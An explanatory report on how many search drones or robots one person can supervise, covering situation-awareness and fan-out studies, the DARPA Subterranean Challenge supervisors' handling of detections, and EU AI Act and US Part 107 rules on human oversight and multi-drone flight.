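The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT, pausing each session three times to ask pilots about the drones and the progress of the inspection. For example, pilots had to say how many drones had stopped, why each had stopped, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. When the correct answer was a list, the score was the number of items in both the pilot's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. A pilot who named buildings B and C when drones were working on A and B would score one third.

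The pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about spare mental capacity to reach a score from 1 to 10.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of inspection progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
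| Points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | about 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining awareness, with a limit of around ten. Their awareness scores suggest a lower limit, because almost all the loss in awareness of drone status came between five and ten drones. Pilots with ten had already lost track of much of what was happening to their drones. Most of the professional pilots also considered five drones realistic for real flights. One said that ten would be pushing it and that he would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

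Awareness of progress held up better. Pilots' scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. The researchers credit the cloud of dots. A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that fifteen drones spread over five buildings leave few buildings empty, so a pilot who answers "all of them" is usually close. Scores for judging how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

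A study of six pilots can reveal a large effect but is too small to establish a limit on fleet size. The paper reports no significance tests. If each pilot's scores with different fleet sizes were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in drone awareness between 5 and 10 drones would be about 0.02 to 0.44. Between 10 and 15 drones, the interval would range from a further drop of about 0.33 to a rise of about 0.29. The first drop is therefore probably real, but the data are insufficient to determine whether awareness levels off after ten drones.

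The number of GPS failures also grew in proportion to fleet size. This is realistic, but it gave pilots with more drones more faults to remember. Awareness might have fallen less with more reliable drones.

### Why coverage rose while awareness fell

A fleet's total coverage rises as long as the number of drones grows by a larger factor than coverage per drone shrinks. Going from 10 to 15 drones reduced coverage per drone by 16%, but total coverage still rose by 26% (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26).

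The drones flew and took photographs by themselves, so most of this work could continue even when pilots lost track of them. If two of fifteen drones stand still unnoticed, the other thirteen can still cover far more than five closely watched drones. So pilots replanned routes to finish small buildings first when they had five drones, but mostly left the drones alone and dealt with emergencies when they had fifteen.

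Some of the drop in coverage per drone also comes from a shortage of points to cover rather than from weaker supervision. At the five-drone rate, fifteen drones would have covered 594 points, but only 532 existed. They could have averaged at most 35.5 each, so at least 2.7 points of the 6.1-point drop between 10 and 15 drones were unavoidable. Fifteen drones covered about 91% of all the points, and drones near the end of a job have to fly farther to reach an unfinished point.

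Weaker awareness would do more harm in a search. Nobody in this test had to look at the photographs, so a drone's task was complete once it had taken them. A search fleet could photograph more ground and still find fewer people if the operator had less time for each alert. A drone that stops without the operator noticing also leaves a gap in the search. FleetScape's coloured surfaces are useful here because, unlike the original plan, they show which parts the drones have actually covered.

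### How many drones one person can serve

The number of robots that one person can operate effectively is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. The neglect time *T* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. The intervention time *I* is how long the operator then needs to get it working again. A robot's full cycle lasts *T* + *I* and occupies the operator for *I* of that, so each robot takes up a share *I* / (*T* + *I*) of the operator's time. The fan-out *N* is the number of such shares that fit into all of the operator's time:

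*N* = (*T* + *I*) / *I* = *T* / *I* + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds and each intervention takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 100/20 + 1 = 6. After helping the first drone, the operator spends 100 seconds helping the other five, and then the first drone needs help again. The added 1 counts the drone the operator is working on while the others fly alone.

Confirming detections adds work outside this cycle. Suppose that each drone sends *a* alerts per second, that the operator needs *c* seconds to judge each one, and that the drone flies on in the meantime. The fan-out is then

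*N* = 1 / ( *I* / (*T* + *I*) + *ac* )

Without alerts, the drone in the example takes up 16.7% of the operator's time. One alert every two minutes, at 15 seconds each, adds 12.5 percentage points. The total is 29.2%, and the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.4.

Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out for their drones before the main test. Each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 263/24.8 = 10.6. They used Olsen and Wood's formula from *Fan-out*, which has no "plus one". The calculation doesn't need it because the 263 seconds run from the start of one intervention to the start of the next, so they already include the intervention itself. The table adds invented alert rates to both kinds of drone, again at 15 seconds per alert.

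| Alerts from each drone | Fan-out, drone from the example | Fan-out, FleetScape drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| One every 4 minutes | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| One every 2 minutes | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| One every minute | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Without alerts, one person can supervise four or five more drones when using the more independent type. With an alert every minute, the increase is half a drone. A rescue service that wants a larger fleet may therefore benefit more from a detector with fewer false alarms than from better automatic flight.

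### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time and that the operator responds immediately. In practice, requests arrive unevenly, so some drones wait while the operator is busy. Others wait because the operator has not noticed the problem. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included these waits in a simulation with several drones, which reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from the operator's loss of situation awareness.

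In the same study, capacity still dropped by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. The FleetScape pilots used much the same method with fifteen drones. A 36% drop would lower FleetScape's capacity estimate from 10.6 to 6.8, and a 67% drop would lower it to 3.5. The two simulations differ, so these figures are rough, but they show why falling awareness matters even while coverage rises, since the operator will be late to help the next drone that needs it.

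Operators also misjudge how long a drone can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. If a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds but a distrustful operator checks it after 60, the fan-out drops from 6 to 4 (60/20 + 1). An operator who comes back only after 140 seconds could in theory serve eight drones, but each would sit idle for 40 seconds in every cycle. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out, and including the operator's estimate made the predictions more accurate.

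False alarms are another omission. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues made this criticism in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) while working with football-playing robots, long before detectors became common on search drones.

A high fan-out is also not a goal in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen the neglect time by making the robot slower. A drone flying at half speed reaches its next problem later, so one person can supervise more drones, but each covers half the ground in the same time. Slower flight is worthwhile only if it improves something else, such as the sharpness of the pictures. Interventions may also take longer in a larger fleet, because the operator has to remember what each drone was doing.

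Xu and colleagues accept that 10.6 is an upper bound. Delayed signals, poor video and the risk of a real crash would lengthen interventions, and the law may set a lower limit than the operator's attention does.

### HORUS and the search for five tags

A smaller experiment with real robots included a search task, which FleetScape's pilots did not have. In *HORUS*, Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) had participants use two small wheeled robots to find five printed tags in the offices and laboratories along a corridor. Ten participants used HORUS, a mixed-reality map on which the operator sets destinations, watches both robots and can drive either by hand. The other ten saw a large camera picture and drove the robots by hand throughout.

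The HORUS group finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average, compared with 11 minutes 17 seconds for the other group. They also rated their system more usable, at 82.3 against 68.5 on the System Usability Scale. Their training took longer, 18 minutes instead of about 7.

Both groups wore the same model of headset, so the experiment does not compare a headset with a screen. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the map, because only the HORUS group could send a robot to a destination and let it drive there on its own. That ability is probably the main reason the HORUS group was faster. HORUS users often gave the robots separate areas, while the other group tended to drive one robot at a time and leave the second idle.

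Overall workload was almost the same with HORUS (2.43) and without it (2.48) on a five-point version of the NASA questionnaire. The groups were small, so the data are consistent with a real difference of up to about 0.7 points in either direction. Mental demand was somewhat higher with HORUS (3.1 against 2.5) and frustration was lower (1.6 against 2.5). Adekoya and colleagues call the difference in frustration significant (*t* = 2.21), but the averages and standard deviations in their table give a *t* value of about 1.8, below the usual threshold for significance.

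When a robot's software recognised a tag, a counter in the headset went up by one, and the participant did not have to confirm the find. Printed tags are designed for computers to read, so false alarms were unlikely. With a detector that mistakes rocks for people, participants would have had to check each find, and automatic driving would have saved less time.

### Warnings through a vibrating vest

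A supervisor watching several displays can easily overlook a new warning. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether touch could help. Eighteen people watched a simulated car or a single simulated drone on three large monitors. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles came towards it from different directions. In some trials, a vest with 40 small vibration motors indicated the directions. Vibrations on the back showed the compass direction, and in the drone trials, vibrations on the upper chest or the abdomen meant the other drone was coming from above or below.

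| Drone trials | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated situation awareness | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Across the car and drone trials together, participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research found that such ratings follow people's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge. Someone who sees nothing and feels three clear taps may feel well informed because the taps are the only information they have. Participants also said aloud how many vehicles were coming and from where, which could have provided an objective test, but the published analysis covers only the ratings.

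The experiment provides only weak support for the researchers' conclusion that the vest adds no mental workload. Workload did not change significantly, but they calculated that the experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

In a fleet, touch seems better suited to alerting the operator to a stopped drone than to judging detections. A tap on the left shoulder could signal that a drone on the left of the map needs help, even while the operator is studying a photograph, but it can't convey whether the shape in the photograph is a person. The vest's signals were also always correct in the trials, which were short and used one drone. If it tapped for every false alarm, an operator might want to take it off after an hour.

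### Headset or ordinary screen

FleetScape's researchers did not compare it with an ordinary screen, so their results can't show that the headset helped. The closest direct comparison is in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017), which tested conventional and virtual reality displays for several robots, each with and without a feature that made predictions. According to a later study, *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, VR improved situation awareness in that test without adding to the workload, and the predictions made no significant difference. The operators had no more than three robots, so the result is weak evidence about fleets of ten.

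In contrast, *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports an experiment in which people who had to both monitor road vehicles and drive them by remote control missed 7.6% more alerts in VR than with the baseline display. For a search operator, missing alerts is a more serious problem than taking a few seconds longer to place a waypoint. The researchers then designed a new layout to reduce the amount of information outside the wearer's view, the blur towards the edges, and the tiring head movements caused by screen distances.

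Results for planning a single drone's flight are also mixed. *Improving Usability, Efficiency, and Safety of UAV Path Planning* (2019) reports that people planned routes significantly faster in VR than on a touchscreen. In *An Augmented Reality Interaction Interface for Autonomous Drone* (Liu and Shen, 2020), ten people placed a drone's targets on a three-dimensional map, once through a HoloLens and once with a mouse and screen. They were more accurate and usually faster with the mouse and screen.

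Details of the second experiment partly explain the difference. The screen program had separate handles for horizontal position and height, which made exact placement easy. In the headset, participants pointed with their heads and dragged with a hand gesture, and some struggled with the finger tap at first. All ten had used 3D programs on a computer, but only four had used an AR device. Headset users lost much of the time on the first target and placed the later ones much faster, so practice might have narrowed the gap. No drone flew during the comparison.

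Terrain probably matters too. A miniature that the operator can walk around makes heights and distances easy to see, which helps when drones fly between buildings or along a cliff. Over flat fields, with every drone at its own fixed height, a map from above already shows most of what the operator needs. To confirm a detection, the operator has to judge a flat photograph, which an ordinary monitor can display just as well.

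Two people could divide the work, with a supervisor using the miniature to look after the drones and a reviewer checking the photographs at a monitor. The fan-out formula shows no advantage in this split. With an alert every two minutes, two people who each do both jobs could handle about nine FleetScape drones between them. If they divided the jobs, the supervisor could manage ten drones, but the alerts from eight would fully occupy the reviewer. However, the formula leaves out the time lost in switching between a stalled drone and a photograph. It also leaves out that the reviewer could keep answering alerts while the supervisor flies one drone by hand. A test of both arrangements would have to count rejected finds and unnoticed stopped drones as well as the ground covered.

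## A supervisor judging robots' finds in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

In the final of the Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, one person on each of eight teams had to supervise real robots and judge their detections at the same time, whereas FleetScape's pilots supervised a fleet but had no detections to judge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had prepared a course of tunnels, underground rooms and caves inside the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky and placed objects along it, including dummies that stood for survivors. DARPA knew where every object was, so a computer could mark each report as right or wrong.

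Ground robots did most of the searching for the winning team, CERBERUS. It launched only one drone in the scored run, which explored the space above the starting area instead of the cave until a pilot landed it by hand. CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led team that tied with CERBERUS on points, had two drones that rode into the course on tracked robots and used the same kind of detection software as the ground robots. The supervisor judged finds in much the same way whether they came from drones or ground robots. At an earlier round, another team's drones flew entirely by themselves and were connected to the operator only through the screen for reporting objects, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB in the DARPA Subterranean* (2021).

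### Why a limit on reports gives a false alarm a price

DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave each team 60 minutes to find 40 objects of ten types, such as survivors, backpacks, mobile phones and gas. A report scored one point if it named the right type and gave a position within 5 metres of the true one. Each team could send 45 reports, including wrong reports and repeat reports of objects that had already scored. The supervisor could expect the result within a second and could then correct the type or position and try again.

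Up to four colleagues prepared the robots nearby. They could talk to the supervisor but could not look at the map or the finds, so one person had to judge every find.

A wrong report matters because it may take the place of a later one that would have scored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor has ten reports left and expects eight more finds with a 90% chance of being right and twelve with a 30% chance. The best plan is to send the eight strong finds and two of the weaker ones. A find with a 20% chance is not worth sending, because it would displace one with a 30% chance and so give up an expected 0.3 points. With 30 reports left, the supervisor could send all twenty expected finds and still have ten reports to spare. Even a find with a 1% chance would then be worth sending, since unused reports are worthless at the end.

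The limit would have allowed a team that found all 40 objects only five wrong reports, but the highest score in the final was 23, so every team could make at least 22.

### From many sightings to one report

CERBERUS's walking robots ran their detector three times a second on each of four cameras, so a backpack in view of one camera for ten seconds could produce 30 detections. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) explain in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* how each robot merged these detections into one report.

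The software traced a line from the camera through every pixel in the detector's box to find where it met a surface in the robot's three-dimensional map. It took the median of these points as the object's position and drew a sphere around it. The software treated any later detection inside the sphere as the same object and moved the sphere's centre to the average position of all the object's detections.

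Each detection also updated the probability of each object type by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this detection if the object is there ÷ chance of it if the object is not there)

If the odds that an object is a backpack start at 1 to 9 and each detection multiplies them by 4 (these numbers are also invented), four detections raise them to 256 to 9, a probability of about 97%. Once the probability passed a threshold, the robot sent one report and ignored further detections of that object.

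Successive detections, like overlapping photographs, are not independent. The robot could mistake the same rock for a backpack four times in about a second and so reach 97%. Counting only detections made from clearly different positions would be a stricter test.

Merging can also hide a real find. If two people shelter side by side, both may fall inside one sphere, and the robot will report only one person. The picture may show both, so the supervisor should look around the box as well as inside it.

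CERBERUS merged sightings on each robot separately, so two robots that crossed the same area could report the same object, and the supervisor had to notice the duplicate before wasting a report on it. CSIRO's robots compared their finds with one another's, as Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) describe in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*. This had been difficult at a round in 2020 because small errors in a robot's estimate of its own position add up. To avoid confusing a new object with an old one, the robots deleted their record of an object after 30 seconds without a detection, or once they were more than 30 metres away, and reported it again if they came back. For the final, the team placed the objects on a shared map, which the software corrected when robots revisited places that any of them had already mapped, so the robots no longer had to delete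 these records.

CSIRO's supervisor sometimes could not confirm a correct detection because the object was too dark or too small in the picture. In the final, CSIRO also had each robot send another picture whenever it detected the object from at least a metre closer. The supervisor could scroll through all the pictures of that object, and the extra pictures did not add alerts to the list.

### Finds that wait for a connection

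Radio signals travel badly underground, so the robots were often out of contact. CERBERUS robots stored their finds until the connection returned. Their supervisor let them explore out of contact for 5 to 13 minutes at a time and allowed the same time for the return. In the worst case, almost 26 minutes could pass before anyone saw a find. The delay didn't reduce the team's score, because time counted only in a tie, but an injured person might not be able to wait that long.

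Some robots do not return. A moving obstacle trapped one CERBERUS robot outside radio range for the rest of the run, and the supervisor did not realise the robot was still working. Anything it had detected since its last contact would have stayed on the robot.

CSIRO's software reduced this risk by copying finds from robot to robot. When one of its walking robots fell during the scored run, another passed close enough to collect its data and later sent the data to the supervisor. This gave the team its last point in the final seconds. Drones searching a valley without a signal could pass on their finds in the same way.

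CSIRO's display also showed what percentage of each robot's data had not yet arrived. Without this figure, a supervisor can't tell whether an empty list means that a robot has found nothing or that its finds are still on the way.

Keeping every robot in contact avoids the delay but restricts the search. CERBERUS tried this in its second practice run, explored less ground and scored six points, down from seven the day before. DARPA had changed the course in between, so the difference is only weak evidence that staying in contact lowers the score.

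### How the CERBERUS supervisor spent the hour

When a find reached the CERBERUS supervisor, the computer made a sound and showed the picture with a box around the object. The supervisor could accept the find, reject it or change its type. An accepted find became a marker on the map, and the supervisor chose whether to report the find to DARPA. The marker turned green if the report scored and red if it failed. Because confirming and reporting were separate steps, the supervisor could accept a plausible find at once but wait to report it until its position was more accurate or the end of the run was near.

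The queue was less well designed. It showed finds in the order they arrived and mixed gas readings with pictures of survivors and backpacks.

| Minute of the run | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–15 | One robot sent 30 gas reports |
| 15–33 | The team scored no points |
| 37–42 | Another robot sent 11 gas reports |
| 53–60 | The supervisor only chose which finds to report and gave the robots no new places to explore |

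The first 30 reports arrived every ten seconds on average. A supervisor who spent 15 seconds on each and did nothing else would still have had ten left to review after five minutes. Repeated gas reports may take less time to dismiss than photographs, but this supervisor also had to direct several robots.

Tranzatto and colleagues trace the flood of reports to the detection threshold for carbon dioxide. The team had set it at 1,500 parts per million, half of DARPA's official figure, to get an early hint of a leak and let the supervisor decide whether to send a robot closer. The way the software handled updates probably contributed as much. It grouped nearby readings, but the estimated position kept changing as the robot approached the leak, and the robot sent a new report each time. If the new position had replaced the old one in the queue, the supervisor would have had far fewer items to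 check. CSIRO avoided the problem by showing gas readings as markers on the map, more opaque where the concentration was higher, and leaving the supervisor to estimate where the source was.

The gas reports may not explain the whole 18-minute gap, because the supervisor was also directing the robots. Each time the supervisor turned to a different robot, its map or sensor data first had to arrive over the shared radio link, which could take several seconds. In the fan-out formula, this wait lengthens every intervention. The supervisor was also too busy to decide where the robots should drop their radio relays. The robots placed three of their eight relays, although more could have brought finds back sooner.

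The team concluded that a single screen for both jobs would have helped. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an automated planning assistant that another team, CoSTAR, gave its supervisor. A rescue service can also add a second person, which DARPA's rules did not allow. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 pairs of people directed three robots in two search environments. The software let only one person at a time command each robot, which prevented conflicting orders. The pairs coordinated better when they stood around the same miniature map than when each person had a separate one. This suggests that a drone supervisor and a reviewer of photographs should sit together if they can.

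### Objects found and reports that failed

CERBERUS and CSIRO each scored 23 of the 40 possible points. CERBERUS won because it sent its last successful report with more than a minute left, while CSIRO sent its last one in the final 30 seconds. The other six teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2. On average, a team found a third of the objects.

CERBERUS used all 45 of its reports, and 22 of them failed. Tranzatto and colleagues do not say how many of these were false alarms, duplicates, wrong types or positions more than 5 metres off, so it is unclear how often the supervisor saw something that wasn't there. Some may have been deliberate guesses, which made sense near the end because unused reports were worthless.

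The supervisor also corrected the software's choice of object type in two of the 23 successful reports before sending them, and found a third object by watching a robot's live pictures. Without these three points, CERBERUS would have scored 20 and finished behind CSIRO. This is unusually direct evidence that human confirmation improved a result. In all three cases the supervisor did more than accept or reject what the detector proposed, so the team could have lost all three points if the display had offered only "yes" and "no" buttons.

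It is less clear whether the supervisor rejected any real objects. Tranzatto and colleagues write that the team detected 23 objects, the same number that it scored. Taken literally, this means the supervisor rejected no real detections, but the researchers may have counted only the objects that scored.

Every team in the final had a supervisor, so the scores don't measure what the same robots would have achieved alone. A parallel competition allowed no human input, but its robots and courses were simulated. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search* (Robinson, 2022) has a more useful design because it compares the CSIRO system with and without a supervisor in real missions.

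By DARPA's measure, CSIRO's map covered 91% of the course. If the objects were spread evenly, about 36 of the 40 were in mapped areas, yet the team scored only 23. At least a dozen objects may therefore have been lost after the robots had mapped the areas they were in. Many were probably never detected, because the laser scanners that drew the map reach farther than a camera can recognise a phone or a rope, and they can map a wall when no camera has had a clear view of the floor below it. Others could have been lost in transmission, by the supervisor or because the reported position was wrong. A map of where the robots have been exaggerates how much ground they have searched, so a rescue planner needs a separate map of what the cameras have seen at a useful distance.

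### When no referee marks the answer

In a disaster, the operator learns whether a report was right only when the ground team arrives, perhaps hours later. Even then, the team may reach the wrong conclusion if the marker is misplaced. The operator can't send a guess, get a red marker a second later and try again with a different position. If 22 wrong reports had each occupied a ground team for two hours, they would have taken up 44 hours of the teams' time.

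A rescue service does have a limit on reports, although no rule sets it. If every check takes two hours, three ground teams can visit 15 places in a ten-hour day. Sending a team to a doubtful find has a price, as in the competition, because another find has to wait. But checks on real ground differ in length, so the operator should not rank finds by probability alone. A better ranking uses

*pL* / *t*

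where *p* is the chance that the find is real, *L* is the benefit of reaching it and *t* is the time the check takes. When the benefit is the same, a find with a 5% chance that takes 15 minutes to check is worth more per hour than one with a 20% chance that takes two hours (0.2 against 0.1 expected finds per hour). The team should go to the nearer one first, even though it is less likely to be real. An operator could follow this rule more easily if the display showed the travel time next to each find.

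The scoring also gave a phone as many points as a survivor, so the supervisor had no reason to deal with survivors first. The teams knew there were 40 objects and what types to expect, whereas rescuers in a collapsed building may not know how many people are inside. The dummies were also easier to detect than many victims would be. They wore boots, hard hats and safety vests and gave off heat and sound, according to Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare*.

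DARPA's later Triage Challenge tests deciding who needs help first, as well as finding casualties. For the third event, the *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) added a bonus for evacuation and based the minimum benchmarks on accuracy instead of score. These changes bring the scoring closer to the decisions that rescuers face, but a test of human confirmation would also have to give wrong reports the kind of consequences they have in a rescue. The organisers could withhold all scores until the end of the run and have each report occupy one of a few simulated ground teams for as long as the journey would take. They could then compare every detection with the supervisor's answer and count the survivors that the detector found but the supervisor rejected.

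## What European and US law asks of the operator

EU law distinguishes detecting that a person is in a photograph from identifying who that person is. A detector marks a shape that looks like a person, while an identification system compares a face or another physical feature, such as a way of walking, with stored records to find out whose it is. The strictest rule on human confirmation in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies only to identification, which none of the search detectors described so far performs.

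Most search photographs would be too coarse to identify anyone by their face. In Nilsen's thermal example, one pixel covers 9 centimetres of ground, so a face 15 centimetres wide is less than two pixels across. Even at 2 centimetres per pixel, the coarsest resolution SARUAV's makers recommend, the same face is only seven or eight pixels across. But a drone that comes down for a closer look could photograph a recognisable face, so a rescue service could add identification.

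### Identifying a missing person from the air

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with a few exceptions. One is the search for missing persons, where the use must be "strictly necessary", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The ban does not apply to police who compare faces in photographs hours after a flight, because this is not real-time use.

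The exception applies only if national law allows such use. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they must limit the time and area to what is necessary. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an urgent case, the police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

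A volunteer rescue group that isn't working for the police falls outside this ban, but its identification system would still count as high-risk under the Act. Article 14(5) would therefore bar the group from any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately confirmed it. Volunteers could face a stricter check than the police, because the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate.

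The two-person rule makes sense when a wrong identification could harm an innocent person. It would be a poor model for confirming detections, where a second veto means more real finds are rejected. The rule need not delay a rescue, because a team can set out when the drone finds someone lying on a slope and identify the person on arrival.

### What a high-risk system must let its operator do

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but sets requirements for them. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The examples in the right-hand column below apply the article to a search detector and are not part of the law.

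| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a search |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that the detector may find nobody at dusk |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Examine the picture even when the confidence score is high |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Reject an alert, or reopen one rejected earlier |
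| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Switch off automatic tracking without stopping the drone's motors |

Apart from its rule on identification, Article 14 does not require a person to confirm each output before the system acts on it. The provider must match the oversight to the system's risk, its autonomy and how people use it. A drone that starts following a suspected victim while an operator watches could comply, because the operator can still stop it.

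Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A volunteer who can operate the system but has never seen the detector fail would be unlikely to qualify.

The requirement on automation bias is only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since many of the drone experts in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study believed a false detection.

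Article 14 also protects less against misses than against false alarms, because a miss gives the operator no output to override. The best defence is knowing where the detector fails (the first row of the table). Article 15 helps by requiring providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. That figure could still mislead a rescue team if it was measured on photographs of people in clean clothes on open ground.

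### Does a person detector count as high-risk?

All of this applies to a rescue detector only if it is high-risk, which is unsettled. The most relevant entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, is point 5(d), which includes AI systems that dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities in dispatching them, according to the text on the legal website Springlex.

In May 2026 the European Commission published examples of what it thinks the entry covers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, search and rescue organisations may count as emergency first response services, although national law decides which ones do. One example close to a search drone is a system that combines information from rescuers, robots, drones and other sensors to show a commander at the scene where casualties are and, for instance, how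 warm their bodies are.

The Commission places this system within point 5(d) but exempts it from the high-risk requirements because the system only organises and presents existing facts and does not evaluate them to decide who gets help first. Article 6(3) allows such exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for tasks that prepare a human assessment, as long as the system does not profile people.

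An ordinary person-detection model could benefit from the same exemption, but the comparison is imperfect because a detection, unlike a body temperature measurement, is a guess that may well be wrong. The model also determines which photographs nobody looks at.

Another of the European Commission's examples supports this objection. *Essential Services* classifies a program that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a person investigates each flag, because flagging determines which applications get further scrutiny. A search detector's flags similarly determine which photographs get further scrutiny. Unlike checking who qualifies for benefits, however, looking for people in photographs is not on the high-risk list.

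A maker could also argue that its detector falls outside point 5(d). The draft guidelines include systems that warn of a need for emergency services only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send them. The maker could say that its software only detects what may be people, and that rescuers decide where to go. This argument is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, but weaker for software that sends a victim's coordinates straight to a boat crew.

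| What the software does | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Marks possible people in photographs for a reviewer | Outside point 5(d), or covered but exempt |
| Shows a commander where known casualties are | Covered but exempt |
| Recommends which place a team should visit first | Probably high-risk |
| Sends a team automatically | High-risk |

The third row applies to the ranking of finds suggested in the previous section if the software uses it to tell an operator where to send a team first, because that sets priorities in dispatching. The Commission regards a comparable wildfire system as high-risk because the system clearly recommends where to send staff, even though people make the final decision. A provider can't avoid this classification by putting the detector and the ranking in separate programs, since the draft treats connected parts as one system when their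 joint output influences a decision.

Under the draft, classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so adding a "confirm" button does not by itself take a system off the list or exempt the provider from the requirements. Human review can, however, help to show that the software's task is only preparatory.

Police use doesn't make the detector high-risk either, because looking for a lost hiker isn't one of the five law enforcement uses on the list. Those uses concern the risk of becoming a victim of crime, polygraphs, the reliability of evidence, the risk of offending, and profiling.

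Even the final guidelines won't fully settle the question, because they are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. A rescue service buying a detector before then should ask the maker to explain in writing how it classified the product.

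### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Even a detector that is clearly high-risk does not have to meet Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

- The bans in Article 5, including the one on real-time identification, have applied since 2 February 2025.
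- The requirements for systems on the Annex III list, which include Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- The requirements for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

A system in use before its compliance date comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities eventually have to comply anyway, so this exemption is little help to a company that sells detectors to fire brigades. It could matter more to the maker of a program that only volunteer groups use. It is hard to say in general whether retraining a detector on snowy photographs would count as a significant change.

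### One pilot, one drone in the United States

Aviation law governs the flight whether or not the drone carries a detector. The main US rules for small civil drones are in *Part 107* of the federal regulations (eCFR). Section 107.35 forbids a person to act as the pilot at the controls, the responsible pilot or the visual observer for more than one drone at a time. The responsible pilot has the final say over the flight and must be able to direct the drone.

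The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the one-drone rule. Operators need this waiver to fly a swarm, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The firm's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces an FAA sample that covers four drones and explains how the flight will remain safe.

The pilot must also be able to see the drone throughout the flight without binoculars or a camera. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this rule is a serious limitation in disasters, when the area needing help may stretch for dozens of miles. Flying out of sight requires another waiver.

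An emergency on the ground does not clearly remove these restrictions. Section 107.21 lets a pilot break the rules as far as necessary in an "in-flight emergency requiring immediate action". That wording fits a pilot avoiding a helicopter much better than a team planning to launch six drones to search for a missing person. Police and fire departments can also fly as public aircraft operators under a separate FAA authorisation instead of Part 107.

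Flying closer to confirm a detection can break US law if the drone passes over the person. Part 107 generally forbids flying over people who are not taking part in the operation, such as a missing hiker, unless they are under cover or the flight meets extra safety conditions. If the flight does not meet those conditions, the pilot should take the closer picture from one side instead of from directly above.

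### The delayed rule for flights out of sight

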